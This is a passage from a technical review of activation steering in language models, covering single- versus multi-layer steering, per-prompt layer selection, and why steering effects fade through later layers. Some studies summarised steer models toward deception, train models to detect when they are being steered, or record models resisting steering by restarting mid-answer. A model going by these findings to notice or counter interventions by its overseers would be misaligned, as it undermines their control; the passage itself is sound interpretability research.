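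Training also sets each vector's length, so nobody has to choose a steering coefficient, and both the single-layer and all-layer versions can reach a suitable strength. The comparison still isn't fully equal, because the all-layer version of Qwen trains 28 vectors instead of one. Even so, Sinii and colleagues show that one well-chosen vector can produce much of the effect of steering every layer, and that a single-layer baseline can look weak simply because its direction is poor.

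### The same result with different doses

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tuned one-layer and many-layer steering separately and found that they performed almost equally well. They steered OLMo-2-7B to write answers that were unfaithful to a supplied document, then used these answers to train a detector of unfaithful answers. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector.

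The best detector trained on answers from single-layer steering scored 0.692, with a steering strength of 9 at layer 6. The best detector trained on answers from all-layer steering scored 0.697, with a steering strength of 0.7. The difference of 0.005 is far too small to show that either method is better.

The steering vectors all had length 1, so the doses are easy to compare. In this 32-layer model, the all-layer pushes had a total size of 22.4 and an energy of 15.7, while the single-layer push had a size of 9 and an energy of 81. Steering one layer therefore achieved practically the same performance with less than half the total size but five times the energy.

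All-layer steering was easier to tune because there was no layer to choose. Deshpande and colleagues tried seven strengths for it, compared with 24 combinations of layer and strength for single-layer steering. Half of the 24 single-layer runs produced a better detector than data from ordinary prompting. For all-layer steering, the paper reports 12 successes out of 28 in this comparison but 19 out of 28 in its main results on unfaithfulness. The 28 all-layer runs on unfaithfulness also include three other ways of computing the vectors. The two approaches are therefore harder to compare on reliability than on best scores. The direct comparison also covers only one behaviour and one kind of steering vector.

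### The number of layers as a dial

A controller can also set the dose by changing how many layers it steers. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) does this with DIRECTER, a method that makes models attend more to instructions. DIRECTER multiplies the attention keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor α instead of adding vectors. A token's key is the vector that the model compares with other tokens' query vectors to compute how much attention they give it.

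At each new token, DIRECTER first steers all layers and takes the steered model's most probable token. It accepts this token only if the unsteered model also gives it a high enough probability, which in the best setting is at least half that of the unsteered model's most probable token. If that token has a probability of 0.6, for example, the steered token needs at least 0.3. If the steered token fails this test, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, keeping those that affect the model most, and tries again. If every attempt fails, it leaves the token unsteered. Across three benchmarks, the average score rose from 70.0 to 76.5.

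The researchers varied the number of layers because α gave them little control over the size of the change in the model's internal states. As they raised α, the change almost immediately stopped growing, whereas adding layers one after another made it grow smoothly. The way attention works may explain why α's effect levels off. Suppose an instruction token has an attention score of 1 and the only other token has a score of 0. The instruction then gets 73% of the attention. Multiplying its key by two raises this to 88%, and multiplying it by five raises it to 99%, so larger multiples add almost nothing.

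A steering vector's coefficient doesn't have this limit, so the finding may not apply to ordinary steering. In this test, Kang and Kim measured changes in internal states rather than behaviour. Their result is a reason to treat the number of layers as part of the dose, but it doesn't show that many weak pushes are better than one strong push.

MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues, also varies the number of steered layers. Skifstad and colleagues cite it in support of steering every layer. MERA uses a linear probe to predict how wrong the model's answer will be, and applies LiSeCo's correction only at the layers and tokens where the predicted error exceeds a threshold.

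MERA chooses the threshold by testing several candidates on a separate set of examples and requiring an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10 candidates and 1,000 examples, for instance, accuracy must rise by more than 6.2 percentage points to meet the researchers' standard. If no candidate meets it, MERA leaves the model unsteered.

The MERA paper's stated contributions don't include a comparison between steering one layer and steering all layers. MERA's success could come from its directions, its threshold or the number of layers it steers, so it is weak evidence that steering every layer works best. A method that checks every layer may also steer only a few of them.

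### What each comparison held equal

| Study and comparison | Held equal | Better side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Góral and colleagues: Gaussian against random, uniform and box schedules | Total push | Gaussian on both models |
| Góral and colleagues: Gaussian against one layer | Tuning data, but not total push | Gaussian on five or six of seven models; one layer on Mistral-7B |
| Saadatinia and colleagues: CAA at one to four layers | Coefficient at each layer | One layer, with equal toxicity reduction and less damage on Gemma |
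| Saadatinia and colleagues: CAA at one layer or the last three | Perplexity limits, with the best coefficient for each | Three layers in four of five cases, by small margins |
| Kunda and colleagues: one layer against all | Target styles, but not total push or adapters | All layers on Qwen and, slightly, Gemma; one layer on Mistral |
| Sinii and colleagues: one trained vector against one per layer | Training method | All layers under sampling; several single layers matched them when the model always took the likeliest token |
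| Deshpande and colleagues: one layer against all | Task and type of vector, with strength tuned separately | Neither (0.692 against 0.697) |
| Kang and Kim: number of layers against scaling factor | Neither dose nor effect | Number of layers, as a smoother dial |

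## Choosing which layers to steer for each input

In most comparisons of steering one layer with steering many, the same layers are steered on every prompt. If the best layers differ between prompts, a fixed set will suit some prompts and harm others, and its average result will depend on the mix of prompts. Engineers call the general problem of choosing where to apply control, and how few locations are enough, actuator placement.

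### Actuator placement in linear systems

Ballotta and Joseph (2026), in *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, look for the smallest set of actuators that makes a linear system controllable. The system multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, and each actuator pushes the state in a fixed direction. Without pushes, each step multiplies certain weighted sums of the numbers in the state by a constant factor (an eigenvalue of the matrix). If no chosen actuator affects one of these sums, the pushes can't change it and the system isn't controllable. If several independent sums share a factor, controlling them requires at least as many independent actuators, because a single actuator would always change them in a fixed ratio to each other.

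Finding the smallest set of actuators is an integer linear program. Each actuator gets a variable that is 1 if the designer chooses it and 0 if not, and a solver minimises the number chosen while giving every factor enough independent actuators. Ballotta and Joseph prove that this program is equivalent to set multicover if the actuators are independent enough, meaning that if a factor needs two actuators, for example, any two that affect it suffice. In set multicover, one picks as few sets as possible so that every item appears in a required number of them. Here each actuator is a set, and its items are the factors whose sums it affects. The independence condition always holds when no two independent sums share a factor.

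The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A common shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly picks the actuator that covers the most uncovered factors. It can pick more actuators than necessary. Suppose one actuator covers factors 1, 2 and 3, another covers 4, 5 and 6, and a third covers 2, 3, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks the third actuator first and then still needs the other two, which would have been enough on their own. With p factors, it never picks more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p times the minimum number of actuators, which is about 2.9 times for ten factors. In Ballotta and Joseph's tests on random networks, it picked up to three times as many actuators as necessary in smaller systems, but found the minimum, a single actuator, in systems with about 50 or more state variables.

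These theorems don't apply directly to language models, where every layer has a different Jacobian and acts only once. Steering also usually targets one score, which makes it easier to choose layers. In an exactly linear network with pushes of a fixed size, the best three layers are the three with the highest gains, so gain curves like those predicted for GPT-2 would be enough to choose them. The choice becomes hard only if steering at one layer strengthens or weakens the effect of steering at another.

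### Trying every set of three layers

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of layers matters by trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question. They used two models with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and six persona traits, such as conscientiousness and the desire to create allies. Each question is a statement to be answered yes or no. For the desire to create allies, the answer that fits the trait is yes for "I work best with others who share my goal" and no for "I hate helping others". The score is the probability of the answer that fits the trait, counting only yes and no. The steering vectors are differences in means, as in Contrastive Activation Addition.

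One experiment compared the best triple of layers for each question with a much simpler choice, the three layers that had the largest effects when steered alone. Finding those three takes 32 trials instead of 4,960. The experiment covered two models, six traits and two settings of steering strength, for a total of 24 configurations with 100 test questions each. In 15 of the 24, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

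A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, so the size of the gap is more informative. Averaged over all questions, the gap was at most about 2.6 percentage points. But the unsteered model already gave the fitting answer a probability of at least 99% on 42% of the questions for Llama and 80% for Aya, so no method could have improved much on those. On the other questions, at full strength, the simple choice achieved 93% to 100% of the best triple's improvement on Llama and 68% to 98% on Aya, depending on the trait.

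Nelwan and Wicaksono explain this partly by how similar the layers' vectors are. Between layers 13 and 19, vectors from different layers have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, and some neighbouring layers reach 0.92. Such layers are close substitutes, so many triples do almost equally well. The simple choice and the best triple typically shared only about two of their three layers.

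They also write that the effects of similar layers don't stack, but their measurements point to a different explanation. Interaction is usually measured as the effect of steering two layers together minus the sum of their separate effects. They report interactions of a few thousandths, about a hundredth the size of the single-layer effects. If they used the usual measure, the effects nearly add up, and when effects add up, picking the layers with the largest single effects gives the best set. If a second similar layer added nothing, this method would often pick three nearly identical layers and waste two of them. On Llama, pairs with more similar vectors did have slightly less favourable interactions, but on Aya there was no clear relationship.

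Many of the best triples contain a layer that does almost nothing. The search had to return exactly three layers, so when it found no useful third layer, it included one of the network's first three layers, where steering has hardly any effect. On questions with room for improvement, this happened 33% of the time on Llama and 61% on Aya. When the third layer was useful, it raised the probability by a further 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya. Averaged over both kinds of triple, a third layer added about 5.4 points on Llama and 2.9 on Aya. Even this gain requires knowing which layer to add for each question, and the search chose the layer by checking against the correct answer.

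### Extra layers or extra push

These figures come from steering at full strength, so going from two layers to three also increases the total push by 50%. In the second strength setting, each of the K steered layers receives its vector scaled by 1/√K. If the vectors are equally long, this keeps the intervention energy (the total squared size of the pushes) constant as K changes, because K × (1/√K)² = 1.

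The table gives averages for Llama over the six traits, with layers chosen separately for each question. The three-layer rises are for the best triple, counting questions that the model already answered with near-certainty as unchanged. The two-layer rises and the perplexity figures are for the layers with the largest single effects.

| Layers steered | Rise in probability, full strength | Rise in probability, 1/√K | Rise in perplexity on "create allies", full strength | Rise in perplexity on "create allies", 1/√K |
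| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15.2 points | not reported | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | about 18.4 points | about 13.2 points | 39 | 4 |

Steering three layers instead of one adds about 8.5 points at full strength, but only 3.3 when the energy is held roughly constant. About three fifths of the apparent benefit of more layers therefore came from stronger steering overall. The pattern was similar for conscientiousness, the trait that steering changed most on Aya. It rose 5.1 points with one layer steered, about 6.6 with three steered at reduced strength, and about 12.9 with three at full strength.

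Even the 3.3 points may come partly from a stronger total push rather than from the extra layers. Three pushes of length 0.58 would combine into one of length 1 if they were perpendicular, but these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.65, so the combined length is about 1.5. Checking this would require a comparison with one layer steered at 1.5 times its normal strength, which is missing.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also steered all 32 layers on every question. On Llama, doing this at full strength lowered the probability of the fitting answer by 12 to 32 points and often reduced the text to repeated symbols. At 1/√32 of full strength, which uses the same total energy as steering one layer at full strength, it raised the probability by an average of 9.2 points and required no layer selection. The best fixed single layer raised it by only 7.8 points, even though the researchers had picked that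 layer using the test questions. But steering all layers at the reduced strength raised perplexity by 14 on "create allies", compared with 2 for the single layer. On Aya, steering all layers had almost no effect at either strength, while the best fixed layer raised the probability by about 2 points.

### The damage a fixed set can do

Steering the same layers for every question is riskier when more layers are steered. Nelwan and Wicaksono built fixed sets from the layers with the highest average effects for each trait. For the trait of claiming conscious experience, Llama's probability of giving the fitting answer was 81.7% without steering, 89.2% with one fixed layer, 88.7% with two, and 73.6% with three.

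The next table uses answer counts instead of probabilities to show where the damage comes from. It covers all 2,400 test runs across both models and both strength settings.

| Layers steered | Fixed set: answers corrected | Fixed set: answers spoiled | Chosen per question: answers corrected | Chosen per question: answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 140 | 12 | 146 | 0 |
| 2 | 201 | 35 | 203 | 0 |
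| 3 | 223 | 96 | 228 | 0 |
| 5 | 228 | 249 | 233 | 0 |

The fixed sets of layers corrected almost as many answers as the layers chosen per question, but they also made many correct answers wrong. Their net benefit rose from 128 answers with one layer to 166 with two, then fell to 127 with three. The zeros in the last column are expected, because the per-question method chose its layers by checking them against the correct answer.

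The steering vector tends to push the model towards the same answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question. On Llama, fixed sets of layers that lowered the probability of a correct "no" also raised the probability of a correct "yes" by about 10 to 19 points. Choosing layers for each question avoids this problem because the same vector can push towards "yes" at one layer and "no" at another.

Selection may work mostly by identifying which answer to push towards. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this by steering each question with the layers that worked best for another. For Llama and the trait of maximising impact on the world, a question's own best triple of layers raised the probability by 33.0 points. Layers borrowed from a question with the same correct answer raised it by 30.0, and layers from a question with the opposite answer by only 13.0. A question's own layers did better than borrowed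 ones for every trait on both models, so tailoring layers to the question does help, though in this example it accounted for only 3 of the 33 points.

The fixed set achieved 16.3 points for the same trait. Two fixed sets, one for questions that call for yes and one for those that call for no, could therefore have closed most of the gap, though Nelwan and Wicaksono did not test such a pair. The best pair must do at least as well as the average borrowed triple, which beat the single fixed set on five of Llama's six traits and three of Aya's.

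Severe damage to fluency was much more concentrated. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a failure as severe when the perplexity of the model's explanation rose by more than 100. Of the 942 severe failures, 915 occurred on Llama with "create allies", where the number grew from 30 with three layers to 624 with five. They attribute these failures to the direction of the push rather than its size, because the length of the final state stayed about the same when the text collapsed. But all 942 occurred at full strength and none at 1/√K, so the size of the push also mattered.

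### Predicting the best layer from the prompt

A selector for practical use can't check each layer against the correct answer, so Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, trained a small neural network to predict the best single layer from the prompt. They first proved that the best layer can depend on the input, using an invented model whose state is two numbers and whose second layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. A higher score means more of the desired behaviour.

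| State at layer 1 | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

In every row, steering one layer raises the score and steering the other lowers it. Starting from (1, −32), steering at layer 1 gives (2, −38), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0). This differs from the unsteered output only in the first number, and that change raises the score. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), which lowers the score because small positive values of the second number are penalised. The researchers picked the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

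Gadgil and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 behaviours. They tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on each question and fitted a line to the log-odds of the desired answer. The slope of this line is the question's steerability. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen. Using each question's best layer would have raised average steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen.

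With ordinary difference-in-means vectors, the predictor raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 on Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 on Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the possible improvement. Learn to Steer, which computes a separate vector for each input, reached 2.10 on Llama and 1.89 on Qwen at a fixed layer. In these tests, adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer. Doing both gave the best results, 2.36 on Llama and 2.07 on Qwen.

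On two open-ended tasks, truthfulness and safety, the predictor picked the right layer only about 40% to 45% of the time. Steering usually improved anyway, and Gadgil and colleagues point out that the second- or third-best layer can still beat a fixed one. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, which may explain why narrowly missing the right layer does little harm.

They also steered the two or three layers the predictor ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with difference-in-means vectors, but one layer was still better with Learn to Steer. On the open-ended tasks, two or three layers generally did better than one, though each extra layer increased the total amount of steering.

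### Predicting several layers and when to stop

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this predictor to several layers. Their selector needs no correct answers once trained, and it has three parts:

- A ranking network scores all 32 layers. Its input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compressed from 1,024 numbers to 25. The researchers trained it on 200 questions per trait, using the measured effect of each layer.
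- A classifier uses the same 25 numbers to predict whether the fitting answer is yes or no. It was wrong on 3.4% of the test questions.
- A stopping rule adds layers in ranked order and runs a short test after each one. It stops when another layer no longer makes the predicted answer more likely, or when the model becomes too unlikely to answer yes or no at all. The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the predicted answer a probability below 50%.

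On questions with room for improvement, using the ranking alone to choose three layers per question recovered an average of 93% of the best triple's improvement on Llama and 65% on Aya. The ranking's advantage over the fixed set on these questions was statistically significant in only three of 12 configurations on Llama and none on Aya. Much of its overall advantage came from leaving already correct answers alone. LiSeCo's limits serve the same purpose more simply.

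With the stopping rule, the selector used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya. Compared with always steering three layers, the rule raised the average improvement over all questions from 8.6 to 8.9 points and reduced severe fluency failures from five to three. For "create allies" on Llama, it cut the rise in perplexity from 45 to 20, but also cut the improvement from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

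Yes-or-no questions are unusually easy for the selector. A simple classifier can predict the fitting answer from the prompt about 97% of the time, so a program could print that answer without steering the model. Most open-ended requests have no single correct word to predict or test for. Nelwan and Wicaksono acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended generation against human preferences or checked whether a selector trained on one trait or model works on another.

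### Choosing layers from the geometry of activations

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers for a whole task, using only the activations needed to compute the steering vectors. Each layer's steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired contrasting examples. The method puts the activations on a common scale and treats each pair's difference as a point in space. It scores a layer by the total length of its minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines connecting all the points, and picks the layers with the longest trees.

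In one dimension, differences of 4, 5 and 6 have a tree of length 2, while differences of 1, 5 and 9 have a tree of length 8, though both sets average 5. If these sets came from two layers, TopoSteer would choose the second, where the examples vary more. This is surprising, because the average represents the first set better. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, favours layers where the two groups of activations are well separated and the differences point in similar directions. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, more variation between examples lengthens the tree and reduces the separation. The two criteria can therefore disagree, and experiments are needed to show which one picks better layers.

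The researchers tested TopoSteer on six persona traits and five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering one, two or three layers at full strength. A version that first scales every difference to length 1 beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied once and lost four times. The standard version won seven times, lost seven times and tied once. The researchers argue that earlier methods fail because they ignore how much the differences vary in length, but the version that discards this information did better.

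The results for the better version also show how quickly extra layers stop helping:

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

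Steering a second layer helped on four of the five models, but steering a third helped only on Qwen-3B. Steering the third layer at lower strength might have worked better.

The same researchers compared TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's per-question selector. Averaged over the five models and one to three layers, the selector reached 81.3%, while TopoSteer's standard version reached 78.9% in about half the running time. TopoSteer's better version averaged 81.5%, practically the same as the selector, but that average depends heavily on Qwen-3B. The selector was ahead on the other four models by 0.9 to 3.5 points.

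The comparison is also an independent test of Nelwan and Wicaksono's selector on Llama-3-8B. In their own experiments, the selector raised the average from 77.6% to about 91%. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues started from the same 77.6% but reached only 85.8% with it. Differences in training or settings may explain the gap, but until someone identifies the cause, the smaller improvement is the safer estimate.

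### Inputs and behaviours that resist steering

For some inputs, no choice of layer helps. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that many behaviours were unsteerable at every layer and strength they tried, and that some moved opposite to the intended direction. Bas and Novak (2025) started from this finding in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* and surveyed a broader range of behaviours.

Some backward movement happens only because the steering is applied at the wrong layer. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues on Llama-2, about 25% of the questions moved backwards or not at all when steered at the best fixed layer. Predicting a layer for each question reduced this to 15%. On Qwen, the share fell only from 17% to 15%. On the open-ended safety task, the average effect on Llama-2 was slightly negative at the fixed layer and clearly positive with predicted layers.

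Nelwan and Wicaksono also found wrong answers that their steering could not reverse. The unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test questions, and none of their methods reversed 155 of these answers, even when they tried every set of three layers. However, they never used more than the full vector at any layer. Stronger steering might have reversed some of these answers, but with a greater risk of degrading the text.

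Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with asking the model to role-play each behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed each behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan activist | 67.1 | 88.7 |
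| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The researchers conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The results for public figures fit this explanation, but those for characters are less clear. When the researchers varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. Steering may therefore have failed on characters partly because of the strength used.

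The size of the difference between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had practically no correlation with how easy the behaviour was to steer (−0.05), so it can't be used to predict which behaviours will respond. All steering in these experiments took place at layer 15, so we don't know how many of the weak results would improve at another layer.

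## How later layers and later tokens undo an intervention

Steering can change the activations at one layer without changing the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stories in Space*, when they studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4-bit weights, rates short stories. After every sentence, they asked the model to rate the story's happiness, sadness and other emotions from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activation at the story's last token. At layer 9, the predictions were typically off by about 0.9 points.

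To raise the happiness ratings, the researchers added the happiness probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector and tracked the effect with probes at other layers. Steering layer 8 alone raised the probe reading at that layer, but it fell back within a few layers and the model's rating didn't change. Steering layers 7 to 14 together kept the reading raised through to the output. The paper shows both results only as plots.

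### Three explanations for the fading

The network's own dynamics may shrink a steering push as it passes through later layers. Suppose each layer keeps half of what steering has added to the reading. After a single push of 1, only about 0.06 is left four layers later. A push of 1 at every layer holds the reading near 2, but only while the pushes continue.

This simple version doesn't fit the experiment. Steering stopped at layer 14 of 32, and at that rate of decay less than a ten-thousandth of the effect would have reached the output. Either the later layers preserve the direction better, or the repeated pushes changed something else that lasted. Steering only layer 14, or pushing eight times as hard at layer 8, might have worked just as well, but the paper doesn't report testing either.

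If decay were the only problem, a single intervention at the latest possible layer would correct it with the least input, because the gain is highest there. Repeated interventions are necessary only if earlier layers have to use the concept. In this task they probably do, because attention has to carry information about the story to the later token where the rating appears.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) show how much this timing can matter. Using the same Llama model, they added a concept vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time. From layer 11 on, it did no better than guessing. The better explanation for this failure is that too few layers remain to carry the information to the answer. The paper also attributes it partly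 to decay, because the difference between steered and unsteered states along the added vector shrank exponentially with depth. However, a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer layers than one added at layer 2, so it has less opportunity to decay.

As with the error curves for PID Steering, the push may have rotated instead of disappearing. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added vectors at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, which they had fine-tuned to report steering. A fixed linear map that could rotate the vectors predicted the resulting change at layer 41 with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling alone. A similar map worked for the model without the fine-tuning. In Sinii and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the shift from an early steering vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, although the early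 vectors improved the answers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that the total size of a small disturbance grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank only in the last layers. Saadatinia and colleagues designed CircuitSteer's aligned directions to prevent the network from recovering between layers, but a push that has rotated may not need to be renewed.

The second explanation, which also arose for LiSeCo's language probes, is that later layers never used the probe's direction. Even a perfect probe can have this problem. Suppose a state has two numbers, p and q, where q is some unrelated property of the text and p equals the concept plus 3q. Later layers use only p. The best probe computes p − 3q, which recovers the concept exactly. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction, about (0.32, −0.95), raises the probe's reading by 3.2 but p by only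 0.32. The same length of push along (1, 0) raises both by 1. The difference in means points along (1, 0), because q has the same average in both sets of prompts.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference-in-means direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation, which substantially improved steering and lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

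Bigelow and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since their difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer, but they don't report matching the two kinds of vector for strength. For sentiment, which is closer to happiness than truthfulness is, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference in means. A poor direction may therefore be only part of why steering layer 8 failed.

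Third, the push may have been too weak. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that trained models have regions of activation space within which small changes barely affect the output. The boundaries between these regions become sharper with training and model size. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), this damping is stronger when more layers lie between the change and the point of measurement. A larger push could therefore succeed if it crosses a boundary.

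Steering vectors that work at a single layer can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models scrambled examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, then steered at one layer to restore the right answer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for scrambled and correct examples. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

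That copying experiment doesn't show that repeated input was necessary, even though copying the activation at one layer alone did almost nothing. The last layer's state determines the next token, so copying that state alone would have produced the same answer as the repeated copying.

To tell the three explanations apart, one could follow the whole difference between the steered and unsteered states instead of a probe's reading, and then change one thing at a time:

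| Explanation | Difference between the steered and unsteered states | What should work at a single layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later layers erase the push | Shrinks with depth | A push at a later layer |
| Later layers don't use the direction | Persists, but the output stays the same | Another direction at layer 8 |
| The push is too weak | Shrinks if small, persists if large | A stronger push at layer 8 |

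The most useful experiment would compare steering along the probe direction with steering along the difference in means, each at layer 8 alone and at layers 7 to 14, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. If the difference in means works at layer 8 and the probe direction fails there at every strength, the probe direction was the problem. If both fail at layer 8 alone but work at layers 7 to 14, the better explanation is that the steering effect decays in later layers.

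Shih and colleagues also tried adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, and they found no evidence that the model quickly turned it into a lasting state of its own. But the test is hard to interpret if the added vector fades between the two layers. If it has shrunk to 0.3 of its original size, subtracting the full vector leaves −0.7 of it, which could itself cancel an effect that had already taken hold.

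### Self-repair and standing opposition

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, a term from experiments that delete part of a network, for instance by setting its output to zero. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed one attention layer and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could have taught it to cope with missing parts.

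In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda deleted individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They found that many later layers compensated for the deleted head, but this self-repair was incomplete and noisy. They attributed part of it to normalisation and part to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent compensation comes from interactions already present in the undisturbed model, rather than from a reaction to the intervention. In their account, some later components already counteract an earlier one. Deleting the earlier component leaves them nothing to counteract, so their opposing effect disappears and they seem to compensate for the deletion.

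They tested this by asking four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. They then varied the core's signal, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the right answer follows

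E(λ) = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for that component. If b = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, +1 at the halfway point and +4 when the core's signal is reversed. Someone who looked only before and after the change would conclude that it had come to the rescue, although γ never changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

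Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases checked. The high proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the components were selected for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

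The dose scale also shows why deleting a neuron can mislead. If a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4. This pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement, rather than only removing its information.

Much of this should also apply to steering, since adding a vector along the core's direction changes the dose too. Suppose one unit of dose raises the concept score by 5 directly and lowers it by 3 through counterweights. The net gain is 2, so steering loses 60% of its direct effect at any strength. Adding the vector again at other layers before the counterweights doesn't avoid this loss, though a stronger vector can make up for it. Adding the vector after the counterweights avoids the loss.

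Fixed opposition is already included in the Jacobians, so an open-loop schedule based on measured gains accounts for it. Repair that starts only after a disturbance, or varies from prompt to prompt, would need live feedback. An integral term could help against either kind of resistance if the resistance lasted over enough layers.

The comparison with deletion has limits. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed the core's signal but never raised it above normal, which steering often does. Beyond full reversal, the response levelled off. If opposition also levels off when steering strengthens a signal, large pushes will lose a smaller share of their effect than small ones. The experiments also covered only one task, with the answer read at a single token. And deletion removes information that other components may be able to recover from earlier tokens, while an added vector leaves the original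 information in place, where it competes with the vector.

### Corrections in the middle of an answer

Fading and self-repair happen within one forward pass, but a model can also return to its original topic over many tokens. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet. While each model answered, they used a single sparse autoencoder feature at one layer to steer every generated token towards an unrelated concept. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

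In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while answering a question about how to calculate a probability. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second, which included an out-of-place reference to optics, scored 75.

The language model Claude 4.5 Haiku split each steered answer wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved its score in about half of those, or 3.8% of all answers. This success rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so steering caused them.

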